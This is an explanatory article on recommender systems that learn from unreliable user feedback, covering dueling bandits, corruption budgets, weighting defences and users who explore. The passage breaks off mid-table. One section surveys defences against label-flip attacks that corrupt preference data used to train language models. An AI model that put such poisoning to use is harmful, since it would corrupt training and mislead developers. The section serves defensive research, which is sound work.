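# Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback in Recommender Systems: Users Who Learn, Err or Explore

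## What user feedback says and how it goes wrong

A recommender system is software that chooses which songs, films, articles or products to show a particular person from a catalogue too large to search by hand. It bases its choices on feedback such as clicks, skips, purchases and ratings. Most designs assume that users know what they like and that their feedback reflects it with slight noise. This convenient assumption is often false, because people click out of curiosity, judge a whole genre on one bad record and change their minds, and some feedback comes from bots. A line of machine-learning research that took shape in the early 2020s examines what a system can still learn under these conditions and how much worse it must perform. Some of this work assumes that wrong feedback comes from an adversary, some models users who learn their own tastes as they go, and some assumes only that users'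 errors shrink over time.

Suppose Nora, a new subscriber to a music service, has heard a little folk and two difficult jazz records, and doesn't know which genre she prefers. If she listened to both for a year, she would find that she prefers jazz. Her *true utility* for an item is how much she would value it on average if she knew it well. Let μ(a) be the true utility of item a, with μ(jazz) = 3 and μ(folk) = 2 on an arbitrary scale. Her *perceived utility* is her current estimate of μ(a), and she bases her choices on it.

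### What the service observes

The service sees neither number and has only logs. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from the streaming company Deezer and counts a listen once a track has run for 30 seconds; anything shorter is a skip. Such records are *implicit* feedback, because the listener didn't intend them as a judgement of the track, whereas a star rating or a thumbs-up is *explicit*. If Nora's log shows 30 seconds of jazz, she may have been enjoying it, curious about it, or out of the room.

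Asking users directly would give cleaner feedback, but few people answer. In 2023 and 2024, the film site MovieLens asked members on its homepage how they expected to rate films they had not seen. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, report that 98.8% of the 3.0 million prompts went unanswered.

Theoretical models simplify user feedback. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2021) have the system offer one item at a time, which the user accepts or rejects. The system doesn't observe how much she enjoys an accepted item. An "item" in such a model can be a whole category, such as jazz, so recommending it again need not mean repeating a track. Other models show the user two items and record which one she chooses. The case for comparing pairs comes from web search. In *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems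 as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue and Joachims (2009) pointed out that people tend to click results near the top of the page regardless of relevance, so a raw click count reflects both quality and position. If the page interleaves the results of two ranking methods, the clicks show fairly reliably which method did better, though not by how much.

### Five sources of misleading feedback

*Random noise* comes from the circumstances of a rating, such as the member's mood, the company or the evening. Chen and colleagues split a rating into the film's general appeal, how generously the member rates, the match between film and member, and a remainder specific to the occasion. When MovieLens members rated the same film twice, a median of three years apart, they gave exactly the same rating 49% of the time, and the two ratings correlated at 0.86. Taste can change in three years, so these figures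 may overstate pure noise. Noise stays about the same size for as long as Nora uses the service, and it doesn't push her answers consistently in one direction. The error of an average over n answers therefore falls as 1/√n, so a hundred answers locate her taste ten times as precisely as one.

*Ignorance of one's own taste*, by contrast, biases feedback in a consistent direction: after two difficult records, Nora will underrate jazz in every answer until she hears more of it. In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2022) argue that independent noise is the wrong model here, because her error depends on what she has already heard. They describe the resulting trap, in which she turns jazz down because she underrates it, learns nothing more about it, and turns it down again. Her error shrinks with experience, but only for music that resembles what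 she has tried.

People are moderately ignorant about which films they will like. Chen and colleagues studied 551 cases in which a MovieLens member guessed a rating for an unseen film and entered a real one at least a day later. The guesses and ratings correlated at 0.69 and differed by 0.61 stars on average, though part of that difference is noise in the later rating. The site's own predictions correlated with the ratings at only 0.34. But these cases lean towards films that members expected to like, because a rating followed 10.2% of the five-star guesses about unseen films and 0.6% of the one-star guesses. The study therefore has very little data on films that people wrongly expected to dislike, which is Nora's situation with jazz.

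A user may also know that she is unsure of her preferences and try items to learn more about them, which is called *deliberate exploration*. The user in the 2021 model of Yao and colleagues keeps a range of plausible values for each item, and rejects an item only when another item's whole range lies above that item's range. Accepting an item therefore means only that she doesn't consider it clearly worse than the rest, which is much weaker than saying she likes it. Her feedback is biased towards items she is unsure about. This bias shrinks as the ranges narrow, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of times she has accepted the item. Some users are wary of unfamiliar items, and their feedback has the opposite bias.

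*Drift* is a change in the true utility. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) allows for it by letting the same user click an item at one time and skip it at another. If Nora's taste has drifted since she gave an answer, the answer was correct at the time but usually becomes more misleading as it ages, and the direction of the error depends on how her taste has moved. In music, drift can follow a regular pattern. Across about 11 million interactions on Deezer, Sguerra and colleagues found that the chance of a listener playing a song past the 30-second mark rises until about the tenth play and then declines. They attribute this to growing familiarity followed by satiation. On the rising half of that curve, drift is hard to distinguish from ignorance, because a listener who warms to a song over ten plays may be discovering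 a taste she already had or acquiring a new one, and the log looks the same either way.

*Malice* comes from people who profit from false feedback. The Next Web (2026) describes a common scheme in music: someone uploads thousands of machine-made songs, then pays for bots and streaming farms to play them and so collects a larger share of the common pot from which services pay royalties. TechRepublic's *Deezer Moves to Demonetize AI-Generated Music Streams Amid Widespread Fraud* gives Deezer's own figures for 2025, when fraud made up around 8% of all streams and up to 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, companies that sell the bots present them to musicians as a way to grow their brand. The fake plays don't change Nora's own clicks, but they still affect the service's estimate of her taste if it is based partly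 on the behaviour of other accounts. An adversary chooses the size and direction of the error, can time it to do the most harm, and has no reason to reduce it over time.

### Bandits, duels and regret

The mathematics starts from the *bandit problem*: repeated choice among options of unknown value, where only the result of the chosen option comes to light. *Exploiting Transitivity for Top-k Selection with Score-Based Dueling Bandits* (2020) traces the name to an imagined casino machine with several arms. If the service plays jazz to Nora tonight, it learns nothing about how folk would have gone down, so it has to spend some rounds on options that may turn out to be poor. The usual yardstick for the cost is *regret*, the total value lost over T rounds by not recommending the best item every time. With a_t for the item recommended at round t, *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits* (2021)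 gives it in essentially this form:

R(T) = Σ [μ(best) − μ(a_t)], summed over rounds t = 1 to T

A service that plays Nora folk every evening loses 3 − 2 = 1 per round.

In the *dueling bandit* of Yue and Joachims the system shows two items and sees only which one the user picks. A *link function* σ turns the difference in utility into a probability of choice:

P(Nora picks a over b) = σ(μ(a) − μ(b))

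The function rises from 0 to 1 and is symmetric, with σ(x) = 1 − σ(−x), so two equally good items each win half the time. It is steepest at zero and flattens on both sides. The common choice is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Yue and Joachims also assume that each comparison is independent of the others. This holds for noise but not for Nora's ignorance.

When a service shows two items, its loss, or regret, can be measured in more than one way. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, distinguish average regret, which compares the best item with the mean of the two shown, from weak regret, which compares it with the better of the two. A duel between jazz and folk has an average regret of 0.5 and a weak regret of zero. Yue and Joachims instead take the probability that the best item would beat each item shown, subtract 50%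 from each, and add the results, which gives 0.23 for the same duel. For utilities within a fixed range, the average and probability versions differ only by constant factors. All three measures are based on true utility, so a service that gives Nora folk because she keeps choosing it still incurs regret.

A pairwise choice shows only which of two options the user chose, but Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that learning from such choices is about as statistically efficient as learning from the rewards themselves. Their proof assumes that the choices follow the logistic link applied to true utilities.

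### A choice with an error in it

Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, relax that assumption by adding a single term:

P(Nora picks a over b) = σ(μ(a) − μ(b) + c)

Here c is the *corruption*, the gap between the feedback given and the feedback that true utility would produce, beyond the independent noise already included in σ. It may depend on the pair shown and on everything that has happened before. When Nora chooses out of ignorance, c is her error about a minus her error about b. She values jazz at 1.5 instead of 3 and folk, correctly, at 2, so in a duel of jazz against folk c = −1.5. If she had underrated both genres by 1.5, the errors would cancel and her choices would be as good as an expert's. A taste for novelty enters c as a bonus for the less familiar item. Drift changes μ itself, so it counts as corruption only if the system treats μ as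 fixed. The formula describes *utility corruption*, which only changes the odds of each choice, whereas a malicious party can also cause *outcome corruption* by flipping the recorded choice directly.

With the logistic link, the true gap of 1 would give jazz σ(1), or 73%, of Nora's choices. Her perceived gap is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which gives jazz only σ(−0.5), or 38%. Suppose the service assumes c is zero and repeatedly offers the same pair while her opinion of jazz stays the same. Jazz is ahead by chance about 13% of the time after 10 duels and less than 1% of the time after 100. The estimated gap settles at −0.5, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.9 to −0.1 after 100 duels and −0.54 to −0.46 after 10,000. The true value, +1, lies far outside both intervals. More answers of the same kind give a more precise measure of Nora's opinion of jazz, and so stronger apparent evidence for folk. In practice,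 the 38 or so jazz records she picked in 100 duels would presumably teach her something about jazz, and models of learning users start from that assumption.

The same misperception has much less effect when the items differ more in value. With a true gap of 5, a c of −1.5 lowers the better item's share from 99% to 97%. Corruption gives the worse item the majority only when it favors that item and is larger than the gap, so this happens among items of similar value, where a wrong recommendation also does the least harm.

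### How fast losses grow

Most results in this field describe how fast regret grows with T, leaving out constant factors. Regret is *sublinear* if the average loss per round, R(T)/T, tends to zero, which means the service eventually recommends the best item almost every time. The table sets the constants to 1 and T to 100,000, the horizon Cheng and colleagues use in their simulations.

| Growth rate | Total regret at T = 100,000 | Average per round | Multiplier if T grows tenfold |
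|---|---|---|---|
| √T | 316 | 0.003 | 3.2 |
| T^0.6 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 4.0 |
| T^0.75 | 5,623 | 0.056 | 5.6 |
| T^0.9 | 31,623 | 0.32 | 7.9 |
| T | 100,000 | 1 | 10 |

The √T rate is the usual benchmark for problems of this kind, and Yue and Joachims proved a T^0.75 rate for their original dueling algorithm. At fifty choices a day, Nora would need about five and a half years to reach 100,000 rounds. Over shorter periods, the constants these rates leave out can matter more than the exponent.

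Rates of the form T^ρ come from an assumption about how quickly the error c shrinks. Cheng and colleagues require its size at round t to be at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where the *imperfection rate* ρ lies between 0 and 1. For any ρ above 0, the *total corruption* C, the sum of these errors over T rounds, is then at most of order T^ρ. Suppose Nora's error about jazz starts at 1.5 and follows the bound exactly. With ρ = 0.5, it drops below the true gap of 1 at round 3, and from then on she picks jazz more often than not. With ρ = 0.9, that takes until round 58, and even at round 100,000 she picks jazz 63% of the time instead of the 73% she would without error. With ρ = 1, the error need never shrink. The bound depends on the number of rounds, even if she has spent none of them on jazz, whereas in the 2022 model of Yao and colleagues only experience of similar music helps.

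## Treating wrong feedback as the work of an adversary

A designer can assume that an adversary places the errors wherever they do the most harm, rather than model ignorance, curiosity, drift and fraud separately. A recommendation method that withstands this adversary also withstands any milder source of error, so its guarantee holds without a theory of how Nora thinks. The guarantee depends only on the total amount of error and weakens in proportion to it.

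### A budget for errors

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced this approach for an ordinary bandit problem with K items, each of which yields rewards between 0 and 1 from a fixed distribution. In every round, an adversary may alter the rewards before the system sees the reward for the item it chose. The adversary knows the whole history and the probability that the system will choose each item, but not the choice itself. The total corruption C is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change the adversary makes to any item's reward in that round. The adversary may make all its changes early or spread them over many rounds.

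The main example is click fraud. A competitor's bot repeatedly searches for terms that bring up an advertisement but never clicks on it, so the advertisement looks unpopular and the platform shows a rival's instead. Lykouris and colleagues also give an example without malice, in which building work next door makes a restaurant less pleasant for a while. In both cases the platform receives a run of feedback that doesn't reflect the item's long-run value. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) applies the same kind of budget to clicks on ranked lists and relates it to an earlier model in which fake users spoil a limited number of rounds.

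In a dueling bandit, the adversary can reverse the user's choices, which is called outcome corruption, and C is then the number of reversed choices. This model also covers Nora, although she never reverses a choice she has made. Her ignorance lowers the share of duels that jazz wins against folk from 73% to 38%. If a well-informed Nora made the choices and an adversary reversed about 35 of her votes for jazz in every 100 duels, the log would be indistinguishable from the real one. The slope of the logistic curve is at most 1/4, so a utility corruption of size c changes the probability of a choice by at most c/4. The number of reversals needed to imitate a user's honest errors is therefore, on average, at most a quarter of the sum of their sizes.

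### From a multiplied penalty to an added one

A few false answers can ruin an ordinary bandit algorithm. One standard method, active arm elimination, plays the items in turn, keeps a confidence interval around each item's average reward, and permanently drops an item once its interval lies entirely below another's. An adversary who corrupts only the first few rounds, on the order of log T out of T, can get the best item dropped. The algorithm then loses some expected reward in every remaining round.

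Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of the method side by side. A slow copy receives only a small random share of the rounds and hence, on average, the same small share of the corruption, so a slow enough copy works with almost clean data. When a slow copy drops an item, every faster copy drops it too. The system doesn't have to know C in advance. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the expected regret is at most of order

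Σ (K·C + log T) / gap, summed over the items that are not the best,

where the gap is the difference in average reward between the best item and the item in question. Small gaps make the corruption expensive, and in the least favourable case the bound grows as C times √T. Lykouris and colleagues also proved that some penalty of this kind is unavoidable. Any algorithm that achieves the best rate on clean data, of order log T, must on some problem with corruption of order T^ε suffer regret of order T^ε, for every ε above zero.

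*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) replaced the product with a sum, √(KT) + KC. Ignoring K, with T = 100,000 and C = 100, the product C√T is about 31,600, while the sum √T + C is about 416.

These methods treat every item as a separate unknown, which is impractical for a catalogue of millions of tracks. In a *linear contextual bandit*, the system describes each item by d features, such as tempo or instrumentation, and assumes that the item's value is a weighted sum of them. It then has only d weights to learn, however many items there are, and the items on offer can change from round to round. For this problem, He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, proved regret of order d√T + dC, which matches the known lower bounds up to logarithmic factors.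 Their measure of corruption includes only the error about the item the system shows, which suits honest mistakes better than the 2018 definition. If Nora is badly wrong about opera but the service never offers her any, her error adds nothing to C, whereas the 2018 definition would count it in every round.

Later research studies true rewards that change arbitrarily, which is a form of unrestricted drift. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) explains why corruption can't simply be treated as part of this drift. Drift changes the weights that determine every item's value, while an adversary can interfere differently depending on which item is chosen.

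Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021), in *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption*, applied the corruption budget to duels, with malicious users of recommender systems in mind. Their algorithm works without knowledge of C, but corruption adds a large term to its regret bound. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, give this term as K²C/Δ_min, where Δ_min is how far the best item's chance of winning exceeds 50% against its closest rival. With ten genres (K = 10) and a Δ_min of ten percentage points, the term is of order 1,000 C.

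Saha and Gaillard reduced it to 2C. They run two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm, one for each place in the duel, and each copy records a loss when its item loses. Because each copy's opponent keeps changing, the algorithm must perform well on both fixed and arbitrarily changing rewards. Such algorithms already existed. The result doesn't assume that items have utilities, only that one item beats each of the others more often than not. However, their C is a stricter count because it includes every altered duel between the best item and another, whether or not the system ran that duel.

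Saha and Gaillard tested the method on ten items, reversing each choice with a probability of 20% or 40%. It had the lowest regret of the five algorithms they compared, although all five did much worse than on clean choices. Random reversals are a mild test of a defence against sabotage because they leave the ranking of the items unchanged. Reversing a share p of the answers at random multiplies every item's lead over 50% by 1 − 2p, so at 20% the leads shrink to three fifths of their size. Over 100,000 rounds, about 20,000 choices would be reversed, but counting the choices over that many rounds would still find the best item, so a large C is dangerous only if the errors favour particular items.

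Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, studied duels between items described by features. The table is based on their comparison of the bounds and omits logarithmic factors. Δ_i is the best item's lead over item i.

| Work | Setting | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | K items, one at a time | K^1.5 · C√T |
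| Gupta and colleagues | K items, one at a time | √(KT) + KC |
| He and colleagues | d features, one item at a time | d√T + dC |
| Agarwal and colleagues | K items, duels | K²C/Δ_min + Σ K²/Δ_i² |
| Saha and Gaillard | K items, duels | C + Σ 1/Δ_i + √K |
| Di and colleagues | d features, duels | d√T + dC |

### Giving uncertain comparisons less weight

Di and colleagues assume a strong adversary, who sees which pair the system shows and which item the user truly picks before deciding whether to reverse the recorded choice. Their algorithm, robust contextual dueling bandits (RCDB), counters this adversary by weighting each answer. Let φ(a) be the list of features of item a, so that μ(a) = θ·φ(a) for an unknown list of weights θ, and let z_t be the difference between the features of the two items shown at round t. Each round has five steps.

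1. Summarise the evidence so far in the matrix V_t = λI + κ Σ w_i z_i z_iᵀ, where w_i is the weight of the i-th duel, λ a small constant, I the identity matrix and κ the smallest slope of the link function over the possible utility gaps. The uncertainty about a duel with difference z is u_t(z) = √(zᵀ V_t⁻¹ z), which is high if the past duels say little about that difference.
2. Estimate θ by weighted maximum likelihood, which means solving λθ + Σ w_i [σ(z_i·θ) − o_i] z_i = 0. Here o_i is 1 if the log has the first item winning and 0 otherwise, so the bracket is the predicted probability minus the recorded result.
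3. Show the pair with the highest sum of estimated utilities plus a bonus of β·u_t(z), where β is a margin of error for the estimate of θ. The bonus makes the system explore.
4. Record the answer, which the adversary may have reversed.
5. Give the new duel the weight w_t = min{1, h/u_t(z_t)}, where h is a fixed threshold.

The last step limits the damage from false labels. Reversing one answer changes the sum in the equation of step 2 by w_i z_i. The length of this change, measured on the scale that V_t provides, is at most w_i times the uncertainty of the duel, and the weight rule keeps that product at or below h. One false label can therefore shift the equation by at most h, and C of them by at most hC, wherever the adversary places them. Di and colleagues set h = √d/(C√κ), which makes hC about as large as the ordinary sampling error, so the margin β doesn't grow with C. If all answers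 had full weight, an adversary could concentrate on duels the system knew almost nothing about. In that case, as He and colleagues showed, the usual analysis of unweighted regression gives a margin that grows with C and regret of order C√T.

In the simplest case, Nora chooses only between jazz and folk, and the service has to learn one number, the gap between them. The true gap is 1, and the service is given 1 as an upper bound. Then κ is about 0.2 and λ is 1. If the service allows for ten false answers, h is 0.22. Nora's first answer counts as 0.22 of a vote, and the weight rises with later answers, reaching a full vote after about 155 duels. Because the algorithm doesn't identify which answers are false, it discounts honest ones in the same way and learns more slowly at the start.

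### What C false answers cost

The regret of Di and colleagues adds up the shortfalls of both items shown, which makes it twice the average regret. In any round it is at most 2β times the uncertainty of the duel. The rounds with full weight add up to order d√T/κ, as they would without an adversary. In the other rounds the uncertainty exceeds h, but this cannot happen too often, because each such duel adds evidence and lowers the uncertainty of later ones. Their total is of order dC/κ. The complete bound, up to logarithmic factors, is

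R(T) = d√T/κ + dC/κ.

The service has to supply C, or an upper limit on it, in advance.

No algorithm can beat this rate for every link function. In the proof for the corruption term, one of d items is better than the rest, and the adversary knows which. The adversary replaces the answer with a coin toss in the first C duels that include that item. After dC/4 rounds, at least half of the items have appeared fewer than C times. If the best item is among them, the service has learned nothing about it, and its loss is already of order dC. On Nora's service, reversing about 23 of every 100 answers would make jazz and folk look equally good, so 1,000 reversals could hide the difference for about 4,300 duels.

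If someone reverses 1% of Nora's choices over 100,000 rounds, C is 1,000 and √T is about 316. Both terms are multiplied by d/κ, so corruption makes up about three quarters of the bound regardless of the number of features. The two terms are equal at 316 reversals, or 0.3% of choices. More rounds don't help, because C grows in proportion to T if the rate stays at 1%. After a million rounds, C is 10,000 and √T is only 1,000. The bound is sublinear only if the share of reversed choices falls over time.

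The guarantee can also become too weak to be useful. If the service uses 100 features, dC reaches 100,000 in this example, which is one unit of loss per round. Another drawback is that the defence gives each answer little weight. In the two-genre case with C = 1,000, the first answer counts for 0.2% of a vote and even the 100,000th for only about 5%.

The factor 1/κ can be large because the logistic curve flattens quickly. If θ has length 2, as in the simulations of Di and colleagues, 1/κ is about 57. Their second algorithm estimates the slope separately for each duel. The items in good pairs tend to be close in value, where the curve is steep, so 1/κ drops out of the term that grows with √T. It remains in the corruption term because the adversary can save its reversals for duels between very unequal items, where the curve is flat and a small change in the answers implies a large change in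 utility.

The simulations use 32 items with five features, 2,000 rounds and 45 false answers, about √T. Di and colleagues tried four attacks:

- reversing the first 45 answers;
- reversing answers at random until the budget ran out;
- reversing only those answers that agreed with the user's true preference, so as not to waste reversals on answers that chance had already made wrong;
- making one inferior item win all its duels.

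The third attack especially hurt the competing algorithms because they received only wrong answers at the start. Averaged over ten runs, RCDB performed best under all four attacks, even though Di and colleagues tuned the three competitors separately for each attack and set RCDB using only C. One competitor chooses pairs by the same rule but has no weights, so comparing it with RCDB shows the effect of the weights. In another test, with 20 to 200 false answers, regret rose linearly with their number, as the theory predicts. All the users were simulated, their utilities were weighted sums of the features, and the algorithm was given the correct C. The results support the mathematics, but they can't show how large C is for real listeners.

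### Answers that arrive late

Nora may save an album on Monday and play it on Friday, after the service has made many more recommendations. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays and Adversarial Corruptions* (Oh, 2026) allows for answers that are both late and possibly false. Delay gives each false answer more influence, because fewer answers have arrived. If the system computes its uncertainty from the answers it has received, the analysis produces a penalty proportional to the corruption multiplied by the delay.

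The system knows at once which pairs it has shown, even if it must wait for the answers, so Oh's new algorithm computes the weights from all the pairs shown. The penalties then add up instead of multiplying, and the regret is of order d(√T + C + D). The delay term D is the average delay if delays are random, and the square root of the total delay if an adversary chooses them. The same weight rule handles both wrong and late answers, with C + D replacing C in the threshold. For delays chosen by an adversary, the bound is within a factor √d of the best possible.

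The model also covers *post-serving* information, which is available only after the choice, such as whether a meal arrived hot. The system learns to predict it, and this adds a further term to the regret that depends on how easy the prediction is. In simulations with C = 25 and D = 100, the algorithm had lower regret than RCDB, which allows for false answers but not late ones. The service still needs rough values for both budgets to set the threshold.

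### The same stance in training language models

Developers train language models on people's choices between two answers to a prompt, and these labels can be wrong for the same reasons. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) attributes wrong labels to personal bias, ambiguous context and lack of training, and treats them as rare outliers. Its method penalises the total size of its corrections to the labels, so that it corrects only a few. The method recovers the underlying reward if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the total number of labels, a condition that resembles the one for sublinear regret. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2025) starts from a fixed dataset in which an attack or noise has corrupted a share ε of the comparisons. One of its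 proposed estimators looks for the share 1 − ε that a single reward model fits best, and ignores the rest. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several agents with their own preferences.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents the method most similar to the weight rule. Direct preference optimization trains a language model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model. For a simple class of models, reversing a label shifts the training gradient by a fixed vector, whose length the trainer can compute beforehand without knowing whether the label is true. Yang and colleagues remove the comparisons with the longest vectors or give them less weight. Like the weight rule, this limits the influence of single labels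 without trying to identify the false ones. They also prove a bound on how far an attack with a given number of reversals can move the result. The bound includes the harm from discarding good data, which occurs even if nobody attacks.

### Users who are not adversaries

A method built to withstand saboteurs can also be used for a music service, where most listeners have no wish to mislead anyone. If its guarantee holds for every pattern of errors up to a total of C, it also holds for the patterns within that total that honest people produce. The designer can therefore rely on the guarantee without having to judge listeners' psychology correctly.

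The strength of the reply depends on C. If Nora never stops underrating jazz and the service keeps offering her jazz against folk, her errors amount to about 35,000 reversals in 100,000 duels, and the guarantee is vacuous. No other method could do better from her choices alone, because they contain no sign that she would come to prefer jazz. If her error starts at the same size but shrinks as 1/√t, it amounts to at most about 240 reversals. That is less than √T, so the bound is of the same order as for a user who makes no such errors.

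Even where the guarantee is strong, the weights most heavily discount the comparisons about which the service has the least evidence. For a newcomer that includes nearly everything, and for someone with unusual tastes it may include the music she cares about most. Oh warns that a badly calibrated system could filter out legitimate feedback from minorities as if it were an attack. Assuming the worst case also prevents the system from using information about timing. If Nora's judgement improves, her answers at round 90,000 deserve more trust than those at round 9, but a system that expects an adversary can't rely on this, because the adversary may have saved its budget for the end.

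## Users who try things out before they reject them

A system can give more weight to later answers than to early ones if it has a model of how the user learns. In one of the simplest such models, from Yao and colleagues (2021), the service offers one of K genres at a time and sees only whether Nora accepts. Each record she accepts from genre a gives her a random amount of enjoyment with mean μ(a) and standard deviation 1. The service has to identify her best genre with an error probability of at most δ, using as few recommendations as possible, rather than keep regret low along the way.

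### When Nora says no

For each genre i, Nora averages her enjoyment of the n_i records she has accepted so far. Around that average she keeps an interval of plausible values,

average ± √(2b · log(s·n) / n_i),

where n is the number of records she has accepted from all genres together. The number b measures her boldness, because a larger b gives wider intervals. The factor s may vary from round to round between two fixed limits, for example as her confidence in the service changes. With b = 1 and s = 1, this is the interval of UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm.

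Nora rejects a genre if and only if some other genre's lower bound is at least as high as this genre's upper bound. She always accepts a genre she has never tried. Suppose she has heard two jazz records that averaged 1.5 and ten folk records that averaged 2. The standard interval runs from −0.1 to 3.1 for jazz and from 1.3 to 2.7 for folk. These intervals overlap, so she accepts both genres, even though jazz has the lower average so far. Once she has heard each genre about 34 times and her averages have settled at the true values of 3 for jazz and 2 for folk, the intervals separate and she rejects folk.

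The service therefore learns more from a rejection than from an acceptance, because Nora rejects a genre only when she is confident she has found a better one. If her intervals contain the true values, the service can discard the rejected genre for good. But it doesn't learn which genre she preferred, whereas a dueling bandit always records both items. Nora's estimates also stay the same after a rejection, because she hears nothing. A rejection after only five records may be the result of one unlucky choice.

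### Sweep, then eliminate

Yao and colleagues call their algorithm BAIR, short for best arm identification under revealed preferences. It acts on Nora's rejections only after she has gained experience from trying items.

1. *Sweeping.* The service offers the genres in turn until Nora has rejected each of them once. It then offers a single genre until she rejects it, moves on to the next, and starts a new round with all K genres when she has rejected every one. This phase ends when her acceptances reach a threshold N.
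2. *Elimination.* The service always offers the remaining genre with the fewest acceptances, and drops a genre permanently the first time she rejects it. The last genre left is the answer.

The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, which limits the chance that a genre's true value lies above Nora's interval. For the standard interval the limit is exp(−½ · n_i · 2 log n / n_i), which simplifies to 1/n because the n_i cancels. So her intervals become reliable once she has heard a lot of music of any kind, because a genre she has barely tried has a correspondingly wide interval.

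BAIR drops K − 1 genres, and it can drop the best one by mistake in two ways: the upper bound of the dropped genre may be too low, or the lower bound of its rival too high. The total chance of an error is then at most 2(K − 1)/n. Yao and colleagues round this up slightly and set

N = 2K/δ.

With ten genres, N is 400 for δ = 0.05 and 4,000 for δ = 0.005. At fifty acceptances a day, Nora would need 8 days in the first case and 80 in the second. The proof treats the time of each rejection as fixed in advance, although it depends on what she has heard. A stricter proof would presumably add a logarithmic factor.

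Elimination is much less sensitive to δ. It takes at most on the order of (b/gap²) · log(K/(δ·gap)) plays per genre, where gap is the difference in true utility between that genre and the best one. If nine genres are each one unit worse than the tenth, roughly 50 plays of each are enough.

The sweep could also waste time on rejections, but Yao and colleagues prove that the number of rejections grows only like √N, apart from a logarithmic factor. Nora can reject every genre in a round only if her highest average falls by some minimum amount, and it can't keep falling. With ten genres and N = 400, the bound is about 690 rejections, so it is reassuring only for larger N. In the simulations with the standard value of b, rejections made up at most 2.5% of BAIR's recommendations.

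### Why hidden enjoyment is expensive

If Nora reported her enjoyment of every record, the service could reach the same certainty much faster. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) proves a lower limit on the average number of plays needed in that case, which grows only like log(1/δ). For ten genres, nine of them one unit worse than the best, the limit is about 85 plays for δ = 0.05 and 168 for δ = 0.005. Making the error ten times rarer therefore roughly doubles this limit, but multiplies BAIR's threshold by ten.

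The difference comes from bad first impressions. Suppose the first jazz record Nora hears is terrible, and she then listens only to folk, which keeps averaging 2. She rejects jazz for as long as its upper bound lies below folk's lower bound. Meanwhile, her interval for jazz widens only through the slow growth of log n. The table shows how long she keeps rejecting jazz with the standard interval, if enjoyment follows a normal distribution.

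| Value of the first jazz record | Chance of one this bad or worse | Total acceptances before she tries jazz again |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 in 32,000 | about 20 |
| −1.5 | 1 in 290,000 | about 210 |
| −2 | 1 in 3.5 million | about 2,100 |

Each step down the table makes the accident about ten times rarer and the wait about ten times longer. To keep its probability of error at δ, a service must wait out all but the rarest accidents, so its waiting time grows like 1/δ. If the service could see Nora's rewards, it could play more jazz, and the chance of a misleading average would fall exponentially with the number of plays. Here, Nora keeps declining jazz however often the service offers it, and only listening to other music brings her back.

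The waits are short relative to the odds. An accident lasting 2,100 acceptances happens once in 3.5 million cases, so a threshold of several hundred is very cautious for a user like Nora. The 1/δ rate describes what happens as δ becomes very small.

Yao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat this rate. They construct two situations that differ only in the value of one genre, which is the best in the first and inferior in the second. In both, with probability at least 2δ, Nora's first encounter with that genre is so bad that she rejects it until her acceptances reach almost 1/δ. The two logs are then identical, so the service has to guess, and in one of the situations it is wrong with probability at least δ. (The conference version of the theorem has 1 − δ here, but the proof supports δ.) In their construction, the two best genres also move closer in value as δ falls, which would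 slow down a service with visible rewards too. The argument doesn't depend on this, though. In the table the gap stays at 1, and the wait still lengthens in step with the odds.

### Timid and bold users

For a user with boldness b, the threshold becomes

N = (2K/δ)^(1/b) / s_min,

where s_min is the lower limit of s. With ten genres and s_min = 1, a bold user with b = 2 needs only 20 acceptances for δ = 0.05 and 63 for δ = 0.005. A timid user with b = 0.8 needs about 1,800 and 32,000, because her narrow intervals make her write off a genre after a single bad record and stay away from it longer. Boldness has the opposite effect on elimination, which takes longer the more reluctant the user is to reject anything.

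The service can't choose b, but it needs its value to set the threshold. If it uses the standard value and stops at 4,000 acceptances when Nora's b is 0.8, the bound on its error probability rises from 0.5% to 2.6%.

### The simulations

Yao and colleagues tested BAIR on 1,000 random problems for each combination of δ and K. They drew the true utilities from a normal distribution and set the best item 0.5 above the second best. They mainly compared BAIR with Track-and-Stop, an algorithm by Garivier and Kaufmann. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (2025) still describes Track-and-Stop as widely regarded as near-optimal when rewards are visible and one item is best. Track-and-Stop assumes that responses to an item are independent and have fixed odds, which isn't true of a user who learns. The table gives the average number of recommendations with 20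 items.

| δ | BAIR, b = 0.8 | BAIR, b = 1 | BAIR, b = 2 | Track-and-Stop, b = 1 | Track-and-Stop's success rate, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
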